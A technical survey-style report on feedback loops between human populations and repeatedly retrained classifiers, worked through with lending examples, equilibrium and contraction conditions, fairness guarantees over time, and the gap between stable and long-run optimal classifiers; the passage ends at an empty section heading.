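# Feedback dynamics between human populations and learning systems: models, equilibria and long-run guarantees

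## The loop between a population and a classifier

A lender that scores loan applicants with a statistical model trains the model on past borrowers' incomes, open credit lines and repayment records. Once the model is in use, applicants learn what raises a score, and some act on it by closing a credit line or paying down a card shortly before they apply. When the lender retrains, its data describe people who have already adapted to the last model, and the new model prompts another round of adapting.

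Hiring tests, university admissions and video recommendations have the same feedback loop. A classifier is a rule, learned from data, that sorts people into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". Researchers treat the people and the classifier as one dynamical system, a set of quantities with a rule that gives their next values from their present ones. This lets them ask where the system ends up, and whether a lender that keeps a fairness promise this year will still keep it after ten rounds of retraining.

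In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) simulated a small version of the lender's problem using 18,357 real records from a public credit-scoring data set. Simulated applicants followed an assumed rule for altering three of ten features (use of credit lines, number of open lines, number of real-estate loans), and the lender refit its model after every round. The model stopped changing within a few rounds when applicants could alter their features only a little, but it kept changing when they could alter them a lot.

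### Two rules

Write d(t) for the population state in round t: the description of the people that the classifier can change. For the lender, d is the distribution of features and repayments across its applicants. Simpler models shrink it to one number per group, such as the qualification rate q, which is the fraction of the group that truly has the property the classifier tries to detect, or the group's share of users, n. Write θ(t) for the classifier in force. Two rules drive the loop:

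d(t+1) = Tr(d(t), θ(t))

θ(t+1) = G(d(t+1))

The transition map Tr gives the next population state from the current state and the deployed classifier. G is the institution's update. Under repeated retraining, which the papers call repeated risk minimisation, G(d) is the classifier with the smallest average loss on the latest data, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) introduced the transition map. Perdomo and colleagues had worked with a population without memory, in which a given classifier θ always produces the same distribution D(θ). Brown and colleagues made the next distribution depend on the current one, d, as well as on the classifier. In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the population responds to the new classifier in each round and the rest stays as it was, so that Tr(d, θ) = (1 − δ)d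 + δD(θ). In another, groups hear about a new classifier at different speeds. They simulated three such groups of loan applicants with identical starting data. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one, before the rates converged.

An equilibrium is a state d\* and a classifier θ\* that reproduce each other: d\* = Tr(d\*, θ\*) and θ\* = G(d\*). Both conditions are needed, because a lender that froze its model might see its applicants settle into a pattern and still find, on refitting, that a different model suits them better. The papers call an equilibrium "performatively stable" or a "stable pair", although their definitions do not require the system to return to it after a disturbance. Because this difference is important, this report follows dynamical systems theory and calls an equilibrium "stable" only if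 the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

The model assumes that Tr is a fixed function. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify this, let alone measure how strongly the function responds. Choosing the state is also difficult. When a group stops applying for loans, the lender stops getting data on it. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, point out that two lending policies can then look the same in all the lender's data even though borrowers' wealth changes differently over time under each.

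### A map small enough to compute by hand

Brown and colleagues give an example that needs only arithmetic. Let d be a single outcome that everyone shares and θ the institution's forecast of it. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast of a known outcome is the outcome itself, so G(d) = d. Let the population respond by

Tr(d, θ) = 1 + εd + εθ.

The number ε is the sensitivity, which bounds how far the population moves when the classifier, or the previous state, changes by one unit. Putting θ = d into the transition map turns the two rules into one:

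d(t+1) = 1 + 2εd(t).

With ε = 0.25 and a starting state of 1, the successive states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, converging to 2. The state 2 is a fixed point because it maps to itself.

Let b be the slope of the map, here 2ε. The fixed point is d\* = 1/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives a map of the same form for a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The next prediction is the video's own appeal plus a multiple of the last prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predicted watch times. In his other example, a traffic forecast, drivers jam the recommended route, so predicting lighter traffic there makes traffic heavier, and b is negative.

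| Slope b | Fixed point | States from d = 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | approaches from one side |
| −0.5 | 2/3 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | approaches from alternating sides |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | repeats a cycle of two states |
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows by a constant step |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | moves away ever faster |

The fixed point is stable when b lies strictly between −1 and 1. In that range the map is also a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the gap between any two states by at least a fixed factor. Memory in the population makes stability harder to achieve because the term εd raises the slope from ε to 2ε. At ε = 0.6, a population without memory settles at 2.5, while one with memory has slope 1.2 and diverges.

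With several quantities, such as the qualification rates of two groups, the slope b is replaced by the Jacobian matrix, whose entries give the effect of a small change in each quantity on every quantity one round later. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which displacements along particular directions grow or shrink. The equilibrium is stable if the largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1, and some small disturbance grows if it is above 1. For linear maps in finitely many dimensions, Hardt shows that having all eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value is equivalent to convergence from every starting point. In continuous-time models, such as the one in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), stability depends instead on the sign of the eigenvalues' real parts. A real part of zero leaves this test inconclusive, much as an absolute value of exactly 1 does in discrete time.

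Straight lines cannot have several separate fixed points, so it takes a curve to show what a basin of attraction is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group's qualification rate follows

q(t+1) = 3q(t)² − 2q(t)³,

as it might if becoming qualified paid off only where many others in the group had done so. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, with slopes 0, 1.5 and 0. A group that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.352, then 0.284, and on down to 0. One that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.648, then 0.716, and on up to 1. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system ends there. Here every rate below 0.5 belongs to the basin of 0 and every rate above 0.5 to the basin of 1. The equilibrium at 0.5 exists, but only a group that starts exactly there will stay.

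### Existence, uniqueness and arrival

It is easy to confuse the claims that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique, and that the system reaches it. A system may have no equilibrium or several, and even if it has exactly one, it may not reach it.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no equilibrium. An institution forecasts a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1. No forecast matches its outcome, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. There is no equilibrium because the outcome jumps when the forecast reaches 0.5. Economists found in 1954 that an equilibrium must exist if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. On a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up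 the side, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. At least one equilibrium exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat stretches), and the set of possible classifiers is closed and bounded.

The theorem leaves open how many there are. The curve for q above is continuous and has three.

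Even when the equilibrium is unique, retraining may not reach it. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the classifier is a number θ between −1 and 1, the population responds with the outcome εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the classifier. The loss is smallest at θ = −1 when the outcome is positive and at θ = 1 when it is negative. Only θ = 0 minimizes the loss on the outcome it produces, so it is the unique equilibrium. Retraining from any other starting point alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, as long as it is above zero.

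If the retraining loop is a contraction, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique and that retraining converges to it. The convergence results for retraining rely largely on showing that the loop is a contraction. Recent work treats the three claims separately. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) models several institutions that retrain at the same time. It derives the existence of an equilibrium instead of assuming it, and its central question is whether retraining converges.

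Even when the system reaches an equilibrium, that equilibrium may be a bad one. *Dynamic fairness* (2019) models groups whose scores fade from round to round and rise with success. A protected group with no successes has an average score of zero, and at that score it continues to have none. This equilibrium is stable for many score distributions, because a small change in the gap between the groups does not alter who succeeds. The system then drifts back, and the group remains shut out.

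### What changes in people, and where the loop closes

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide the process behind a decision into steps: a person enters the pool with certain true attributes, the institution measures some features, an outcome occurs, a model learns from the record, and a decision follows. They distinguish five kinds of feedback loop, all of which can occur in lending, according to the step that the decision alters. They checked this scheme against 27 papers.

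| Loop | What the decision alters | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who takes part | people from a group with many rejections stop applying |
| Individual | true qualification or preferences | a loan changes the borrower's actual ability to repay |
| Feature | what the institution measures | a repaid loan raises the credit score |
| Outcome | the result, before anyone observes it | a high interest rate makes default more likely |
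| Machine-learning model | the data available for training | only approved applicants leave a repayment record |

In the two-rule model, the first four loops act through the transition map, while the model loop acts on the update. Even if the people have not changed, the lender fits its classifier to the part of d that it observes through its own approvals. A remedy aimed at borrowers' behaviour would not fix that problem.

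Pagan and colleagues add a strategic variant for cases in which people act to get a better decision. They call it adversarial, without implying malice. A prospective student who learns more mathematics changes a true attribute, while one who only practises the entrance test changes a feature. The two changes can look alike in the data, and Pagan and colleagues note that many papers confuse them, assuming a change in qualification when the intended change is in what the institution measures. The difference matters a lot to the lender because real improvement produces more borrowers who repay, while cosmetic improvement only makes the score a worse predictor of repayment.

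They also advise against calling loops "positive" or "negative", because some fields use these words for amplifying and damping and others for good and bad. Damping does not guarantee stability. In the linear map above, a slope of −1.5 reverses each deviation but also makes it 1.5 times as large, so the swings widen.

Their own simulation has both reinforcing and correcting loops. It follows 1,000 users of a recommendation platform in two groups, one of them less interested in the item on offer. In the sampling version, users who do not get the recommendation leave, and each newcomer belongs to a group with a probability equal to that group's current share. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 within 10,000 steps and stayed there, though this result depends heavily on the assumption about newcomers. In the feature version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest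 by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new observations corrected the error. Palit and colleagues have since added participation to a lending simulator, so that a group the lender repeatedly rejects applies less often. Under one of the fairness rules they tried, women gradually stopped applying.

### Guarantees for one round and for all rounds

That rule was equal opportunity, one of two fairness conditions common in this literature. Demographic parity, the other, requires equal acceptance rates across groups, while equal opportunity requires them only among qualified applicants. For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in the first and 30 in the second. If it accepts exactly the qualified applicants, it satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts 100% of them in both groups, but it violates demographic parity because it accepts 60% of the first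 group and 30% of the second. To reach parity, it would have to reject qualified people in the first group or accept unqualified people in the second.

A lender can check either condition on its current applicants. Each is therefore a one-step guarantee, meaning a safety or fairness condition checked only on the current population. Repeating the check in every round does not tell the lender how the population will change over time. Zhang's *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* lists the long-term effect of such short-term assurances among the field's open research tasks. Equal opportunity, for example, does not depend on how many people are qualified, so it could hold in every round while a group slides from q = 0.4 towards 0 on the curve above.

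Similarly, a lender trained under equal opportunity in the simulator met the condition early, after which the constraint was no longer binding and the lender behaved like one that pursued only profit. Between 15 and 26% of each group never received a loan. The simulator draws on real demographic data, but its borrowers respond by rules that Palit and colleagues chose, so these percentages describe the simulation rather than real lending.

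A guarantee about all rounds requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) gives the standard definition, under the name "positively invariant", for populations whose mix of strategies evolves. Suppose a regulator wants a group's qualification rate never to fall below 0.3, and the rate follows the curve q(t+1) = 3q(t)² − 2q(t)³. A group that starts at 0.4 meets this floor, still meets it in the next round at 0.352, and then falls below it at 0.284. The states from 0.3 to 1 therefore do not form an invariant set, even though each of them meets the floor. The states from 0.5 to 1 do, because the curve maps each of them into the same range. A group that starts there will meet the floor in every later round, and showing this doesn't require a forecast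 of its exact path. It does require knowing the transition map well enough to prove that the set is invariant, whereas a one-step check needs only today's data.

An invariant set can be undesirable. The states from 0 to 0.3 also form an invariant set, and a group inside it never leaves. A system may also never settle within an invariant set. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) describes populations that fluctuate forever within a set of states even though an equilibrium exists. If the smallest invariant set contains only one state, that state is an equilibrium.

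A guarantee can also apply to the endpoint of retraining, rather than to a single round or the whole path. Conformal prediction methods output a set of possible answers that is meant to contain the true one with a stated frequency. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines whether this guarantee holds at the equilibrium that retraining reaches. Such a guarantee would not by itself cover people classified before the system reaches equilibrium.

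### Where the models come from

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied with the continuity argument. In 1993 Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled the loop in the labour market, where people decide whether a qualification is worth its cost, given how employers hire. They wanted to understand the long-run effect of affirmative action, according to a Microsoft Research post on later work in the same line.

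Computer scientists came to the subject by studying how people cheat classifiers. Strategic classification, a term that Hardt and three colleagues coined in 2016, studies a game in which an institution publishes a classifier and people then spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result. In 2018 several papers moved from this single game to the repeated loop. Ensign and colleagues showed how predictive policing can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Hashimoto and colleagues examined how repeated retraining affects disparities between groups, and Liu and colleagues examined how fairness constraints in lending affect the people they are meant to help.

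Perdomo and colleagues first published their framework in 2020, which gave retraining a general theory. The same year brought models of qualification over time. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) a qualified person stays qualified with probability g₁ and an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability g₀, both depending on the threshold that the institution sets. The qualification rate is at equilibrium when losses and gains cancel:

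q(1 − g₁) = (1 − q)g₀.

The institution chooses its threshold in response to q, so g₁ and g₀ also depend on q, and the equation can have more than one solution.

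## When repeated retraining settles down

A lender that retrains its classifier every quarter wants to know whether the quarterly changes will shrink toward zero. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a population without memory, retraining converges to a single equilibrium from any starting classifier if people respond weakly enough to the classifier. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the loss. The proof bounds how far the data move when the classifier changes and how far the best classifier moves when the data change, then multiplies the two bounds.

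### How far the data move

The first bound depends on the distance between two populations, which Perdomo and colleagues measure with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each population is a heap of earth spread over the possible feature values, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. The old and new populations are 0.1 apart if every applicant's use of credit lines falls by 0.1, or if one applicant in ten cuts use by a full unit and the rest change nothing.

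Write W for this distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ for the straight-line distance between the parameters of two classifiers. The sensitivity ε is then a number for which

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of classifiers.

In the credit simulation, a larger ε makes it easier for applicants to change their features in response to the classifier. Each simulated applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against a penalty for changing features, equal to the square of the change divided by 2ε. The best compromise is to move the alterable features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the classifier's parameters. An applicant's features under two classifiers θ and θ′ therefore differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the same bound holds for the population. Only the features the lender measures change in this simulation, not whether applicants repay.

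### How far the best classifier moves

For a classifier with a single parameter, the average loss plotted against that parameter is a curve. The best classifier lies at the bottom, where the slope is zero. New data change the curve, so the slope at the old bottom is usually no longer zero, and retraining moves the classifier to the new bottom. Two properties of the loss limit how far it moves.

Smoothness with constant β means that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss at any given θ by at most β. When the population moves by a distance W, the slope of the new loss at the old minimum is therefore at most βW.

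A loss is strongly convex with constant γ if its curve bends upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. The slope then changes by at least γ for each unit of θ, so the classifier moves at most βW/γ to bring the slope back to zero. A loss with a flat bottom has γ = 0, and a tiny change in the data can move its minimiser from one end of the flat stretch to the other.

The squared error (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y) with respect to θ. This slope changes by 2 per unit of y and by 2 per unit of θ, so β and γ are both 2, and the best forecast moves one for one with the outcome.

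With many parameters the slope becomes a gradient, the list of slopes in each direction, but the argument is the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version. Let L be the average loss on population d and L′ the average loss on d′, and let a = G(d) and a′ = G(d′) be the two minimisers. Strong convexity gives

∇L(a′) · (a′ − a) ≥ γ‖a′ − a‖².

The gradient of L′ at a′ is zero, because a′ minimises L′. Smoothness limits how far the gradient of L can differ from it at the same point:

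∇L(a′) · (a′ − a) ≤ β‖a′ − a‖ W(d, d′).

This second line relies on a standard fact about the Wasserstein distance, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality: if a function changes by at most some constant per unit of data, its averages over two populations differ by at most that constant times W. (If a′ lies on the edge of the permitted range, its gradient need not be zero, but it then has a sign that leaves the inequality true.) Putting the two lines together and dividing by ‖a′ − a‖ gives

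‖G(d) − G(d′)‖ ≤ (β/γ) W(d, d′).

Now run retraining from two different starting classifiers, θ(0) and θ′(0). In each round the two populations are at most ε times as far apart as the classifiers that produced them, and the retrained classifiers are at most β/γ times as far apart as the populations. Hence

‖θ(t+1) − θ′(t+1)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ(t) − θ′(t)‖.

Retraining is a contraction when ε < γ/β. By Banach's theorem, there is then exactly one equilibrium, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The equilibrium is also stable, because each round multiplies any deviation from it by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink a deviation more than a thousandfold, while at 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

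### How strict the condition is

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one example, the loss is proportional to the outcome times the classifier, so it is not strongly convex, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1. In a second, the loss is strongly convex but its slope jumps at one point, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) forever. In a third, the loss is the squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Each retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ, which stops converging at ε = 1, the limit that the theorem gives when β = γ.

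These examples show that no weaker condition on ε, β and γ alone could guarantee convergence. A particular system that violates the condition may still converge, however, and the credit simulation suggests that many will. There γ was 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the threshold for ε was 0.027 or lower. Of the values Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 satisfied the condition. When they replaced full retraining with a single small correction per round, the procedure still converged for the smaller values of ε, although none of the values they tried satisfied the corresponding condition. Constants such as β and γ describe the worst case over all data points and directions, whereas retraining follows only one path.

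The institution can't choose ε, but it can add a penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2 to the loss, which raises γ by λ and leaves the effect of the data on the slope unchanged. A large enough λ would satisfy the condition for any population with finite sensitivity. The penalty also makes the classifier worse, because it pulls every parameter towards zero, and a lender whose parameters are all zero gives every applicant the same score.

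The theorem also assumes that the institution sees the whole population. With a finite sample in each round, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/(2β), retraining gets within a chosen distance δ of the equilibrium and stays there with high probability. The sample size required by their proof grows as 1/(εδ) to the power m, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With the ten features of the credit data, halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the bound is far too large to be useful to a lender.

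### Adding memory

People who have already paid down a card start the next round from where they are. Brown and colleagues therefore let the sensitivity bound both influences on the next population, the current population and the classifier:

W(Tr(d, θ), Tr(d′, θ′)) ≤ εW(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The loop now carries a pair (d, θ) from round to round. Let s be the distance between two such pairs, meaning the distance between the populations plus the distance between the classifiers. After one round the populations are at most εs apart. The retrained classifiers are at most β/γ times as far apart as that. The new distance between the pairs is therefore at most

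ε(1 + β/γ)s,

and retraining contracts when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. For the squared error, where β = γ, memory halves the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 0.5.

Brown and colleagues' one-number example, Tr(d, θ) = 1 + εd + εθ, in which each new forecast equals the last outcome, shows that the stricter condition is needed. Retraining converges at ε = 0.25 but diverges at ε = 0.6, where it would converge if the population had no memory. Even with memory, the outcome at ε = 0.6 would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ if the institution kept its forecast fixed at any θ. The table compares retraining in every round with keeping the forecast at 1, starting from an outcome and a forecast of 1.

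| Round | Retrained forecast | Outcome | Error | Outcome with forecast frozen at 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 1.73 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 7.44 | 9.93 | 2.49 | 3.77 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 9.93 | 12.92 | 2.99 | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 25.96 | 32.15 | 6.19 | 3.98 | 2.98 |

Retraining gives the smaller error through round 5, so an institution that compared the two policies over only a few rounds would choose retraining. From round 6 on, the frozen forecast gives the smaller error, and its error never exceeds 3 in any round.

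Using one ε to bound both influences makes the condition stricter than necessary for a slow population. If only a tenth of the people respond in each round, then Tr(d, θ) = 0.9d + 0.1D(θ). Nine tenths of any difference between two populations remains after the round, so ε is at least 0.9 and the condition fails. The two influences can instead have separate bounds, m for the current population and r for the classifier. Substituting the retrained classifier into the transition map then shows that the distance between two populations changes by a factor of at most m + rβ/γ per round. In this example, m is 0.9 and r is a tenth of the sensitivity of D, so the factor is below 1 whenever the sensitivity of D is below γ/β. This is the same condition as for a population with no memory, so this kind of slow adaptation delays convergence but does not prevent it.

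### Waiting before retraining

Brown and colleagues proved that repeated retraining does not need to wait for the population to settle between rounds in order to converge. They began with delayed retraining, which avoids training on a population that is still moving. The institution keeps a classifier in place until the population has nearly settled, and only then fits a new one. To come within δ of the equilibrium, delayed retraining needs a number of rounds that grows as the square of log(1/δ), while plain retraining needs a number that grows as log(1/δ).

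Waiting for the population to settle before retraining doesn't widen the range of populations for which the argument guarantees convergence, either. If ε < 1, the populations that settle under two fixed classifiers are at most ε/(1 − ε) times as far apart as the classifiers. Retraining on settled populations therefore contracts when εβ/(γ(1 − ε)) < 1, which rearranges to the same condition as before, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. (Brown and colleagues' condition for their delayed method is tighter by a factor of 2, to allow for populations that have not quite settled.) In the one-number example at ε = 0.6, waiting makes each step worse. A forecast of 1 leads to a settled outcome of 4, a forecast of 4 to 8.5, and a forecast of 8.5 to 15.25.

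Waiting between updates reduces the number of retrainings needed to approach the equilibrium. At ε = 0.25, each delayed update cuts the distance to the equilibrium to a third, compared with a half when the model is updated every round. If fitting and approving a model is expensive, an institution may prefer fewer, better-informed updates even if approaching the equilibrium takes longer.

### Groups that hear late

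Brown and colleagues use the same comparison to study unequal access to information. They divide the population into k groups of equal size. The first group responds to the current classifier, the second to the one from the previous round, and so on, with the last responding to the one from k − 1 rounds ago. A natural way to delay retraining here is to keep each classifier for k rounds, so that every group is responding to it before it is replaced.

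The general theorem does not cover this population. A difference between two versions of the first group passes to the second group undiminished, so no ε below 1 will do. A direct argument works instead. Let e(t) be the distance of the classifier from equilibrium in round t. Since the data mix responses to the last k classifiers,

e(t) ≤ (εβ/γ) × the average of e(t−1), ..., e(t−k),

where ε is the sensitivity of a single group's response. If ε < γ/β, the right-hand side is smaller than the largest of the last k distances, and the distances die out. Both plain and delayed retraining converge under this condition, which is the one for a population without memory.

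With three groups and εβ/γ = 0.5, the bound for plain retraining eventually falls to about 37% of its value every three rounds. Delayed retraining updates once in that time and halves the distance. Plain retraining is therefore faster per round, although delayed retraining makes more progress per update.

A 2022 simulation by Brown and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave each of the three groups a full copy of the credit data and ran both methods for 300 rounds at ε = 1, 25 and 75. Plain retraining converged in fewer rounds at every setting, but delayed retraining needed fewer updates at ε = 1 and 25. At those two settings, both methods reached high accuracy long before the classifier stopped changing, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the system had settled. At ε = 75, accuracy under delayed retraining rose much more slowly.

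Brown and colleagues had expected delayed retraining to be fairer to the groups that hear late, since it gives everyone time to catch up. At ε = 25, however, it only reduced the best-informed group's early lead in favourable predictions from 2.37% to 2.09%. They see no clear advantage for either method. The gap closes under both because all three groups respond in the same way, only at different times. Groups that differ in how hard they find it to adapt, or in their starting opportunities, need not end up alike. Ten further runs with resampled starting groups gave similar results, except that plain retraining converged more slowly in some runs at ε = 75.

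Most experiments still simulate a population's response by attaching an assumed one to an existing data set. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that they know of no work that has recorded how a real population's data change across a range of deployed models.

### Equilibrium and optimum

At an equilibrium, the institution's own data give it no reason to change the classifier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Another classifier might have a lower loss on the population it would produce, but the current data don't include that population. The long-run optimal classifier is the one with the lowest loss on the population it eventually produces if the institution keeps using it.

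Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish the two. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X and otherwise 0, and the classifier predicts that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + θX. Here μ measures how strongly X predicts the outcome when predictions have no effect, and ε measures how strongly a prediction shifts the outcome toward what was predicted. In lending, for example, charging higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default makes them more likely to default.

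Suppose first that the population is fixed and that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + pX. The average squared error of the classifier θ is then

1/4 − 2pθ + θ²,

which is smallest at θ = p. The deployed classifier sets p to μ + εθ, so retraining follows θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t) and its equilibrium is μ/(1 − ε).

To find the long-run optimum, put p = μ + εθ into the loss before minimising it. This gives

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

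which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the equilibrium is 0.125 and the optimum is 0.167.

| Classifier | θ | Predicted chance of Y = 1 when X = 1 | Actual chance | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before predictions had any effect | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Equilibrium | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Long-run optimum | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

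The equilibrium classifier predicts the frequencies that occur, but the optimal classifier exaggerates them because this pushes outcomes away from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict. If Y = 1 means default, the lender lowers its error by making the people it marks as risky default slightly more often. An institution at the optimum that resumed retraining would find its predictions too extreme, refit to 0.133, then 0.127, and return to 0.125.

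Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well. Learning means fitting the population as it is, and steering means moving the population to where it is easier to predict. Switching from 0.125 to 0.167 raises the loss by 0.0017 on the existing population, then lowers it by 0.0028 once people respond. Retraining accounts only for the first effect. Whether an institution should seek the second is a separate question, because the institution benefits from the lower loss while the people it steers may be worse off.

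The two solutions can't be far apart if people respond weakly. Let g be the distance between an equilibrium classifier and a long-run optimal one, and let K be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the equilibrium's population the optimal classifier is worse by at least γg²/2, because the equilibrium classifier sits at the bottom of a strongly convex curve there. The optimal classifier's own population is at most εg away, and moving there can lower its loss by at most Kεg. It has to make up its deficit, so Kεg ≥ γg²/2, and therefore

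g ≤ 2Kε/γ.

When the population has memory, the settled populations can be εg/(1 − ε) apart, so Brown and colleagues' bound is 2Kε/(γ(1 − ε)). The bound requires ε < 1 because otherwise the population might never settle under a fixed classifier, and the classifier is judged on the settled population.

The bound can be loose. In the coin example, γ is 2, and a change in the outcome alters the squared error by at most 2 when θ lies between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.4, nearly ten times the true gap of 0.042. The bound also grows with ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the equilibrium and the optimum can lie far apart even for simple responses, in which case retraining is unsuitable for finding the optimum.

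Searching for the optimum directly is harder. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the long-run loss can be concave even when the loss on every fixed population is strongly convex and retraining is a contraction. The best classifier then lies at an edge of the permitted range, and gradient descent may lead to the wrong edge. An optimum is also hard to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an institution can test for an equilibrium by refitting on its current data and checking whether the classifier changes, but to confirm an optimum it has to know how the population would respond to every alternative.

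When the institution can forecast the outcome perfectly, an equilibrium has zero loss, so it is also optimal. In Brown and colleagues' one-number example with ε = 0.25, a forecast of 2 is both the equilibrium and the optimum.

### Which assumptions later work drops

The original theorem assumes that the institution finds the exact minimiser in every round. Perdomo and colleagues also analysed repeated gradient descent, which takes one step downhill on the latest data and redeploys. Their proof required ε < γ/(β + γ) even for very small steps, and they asked whether this condition, which is stricter than ε < γ/β, was necessary. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later analysis by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that ε < γ/β is enough. At a distance g from equilibrium, the gradient on the equilibrium population has length at least γg, and the gradient on the current population differs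 from it by at most εβg. If ε < γ/β, this difference is too small to turn the step away from the equilibrium.

The same condition is enough when each step uses one person's record, as long as the steps shrink over time and the random variation in the gradients is bounded. The institution must then decide how often to deploy. Redeploying after every record works well when people respond weakly, but when they respond strongly it is quicker to collect many records between deployments. This takes fewer deployments but more data.

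The convexity assumption is harder to drop, and modern neural networks don't satisfy it. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Li and Wai proved convergence without it, but only to a classifier for which the gradient of the loss on its own population is small. This is a weaker result, because such a classifier need not minimise the loss even on that population.

The same survey describes work by Mofakhami and colleagues, who measured the change in the classifier by its predictions instead of its parameters. Two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, and borrowers who see only the predictions have no reason to react differently. This approach requires the loss to be convex in the predictions, a condition that neural networks meet much more easily. Because retraining may not converge in this setting under the Wasserstein distance, they had to replace it with the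 chi-squared divergence, which compares the probability of each feature value under the two populations. The chi-squared divergence can be infinite when one population contains values that the other lacks, which excludes the credit simulation, where all applicants shift their features a little. Mofakhami and colleagues had in mind a different response, in which rejected applicants replace some of their feature values with those of other, randomly chosen people.

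Finding an equilibrium requires much weaker assumptions when predictions change outcomes but not features. For example, some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The prediction for a student affects their chance of graduating but not their past grades. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Perdomo later showed how to find an equilibrium in such cases without any smoothness condition or limit on ε. The result requires that one student's prediction has no effect on another's outcome, so it would fail in a school where helping one student leaves less help for the next.

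Other extensions allow more than one institution. Narang and colleagues consider several lenders, each with its own customers, who also respond to what the other lenders do. If the lenders all retrain at the same time, their models converge under conditions much like those for a single lender. Li and colleagues consider lenders that want to agree on one common model, where each lender's customers respond only to that lender. They found that whether an equilibrium exists depends on the average sensitivity across the customer groups, so one can exist even if one group is very responsive, provided the others respond little. Wood and colleagues let people's response drift over time, and Góis and colleagues let people lose trust in a classifier whose predictions turn out wrong.

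None of these results specifies how long a round lasts. The theory assumes that each deployment has taken full effect before the next dataset arrives, or at least that the transition map describes how much of the effect has appeared. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn to respond to a new model. They know of no solution for an institution that must learn from real deployments at that pace. If a lender needs a year per round and its distance from equilibrium shrinks by a tenth each round, reducing that distance a thousandfold takes 66 years.

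## When retraining cycles, runs away or depends on the starting point

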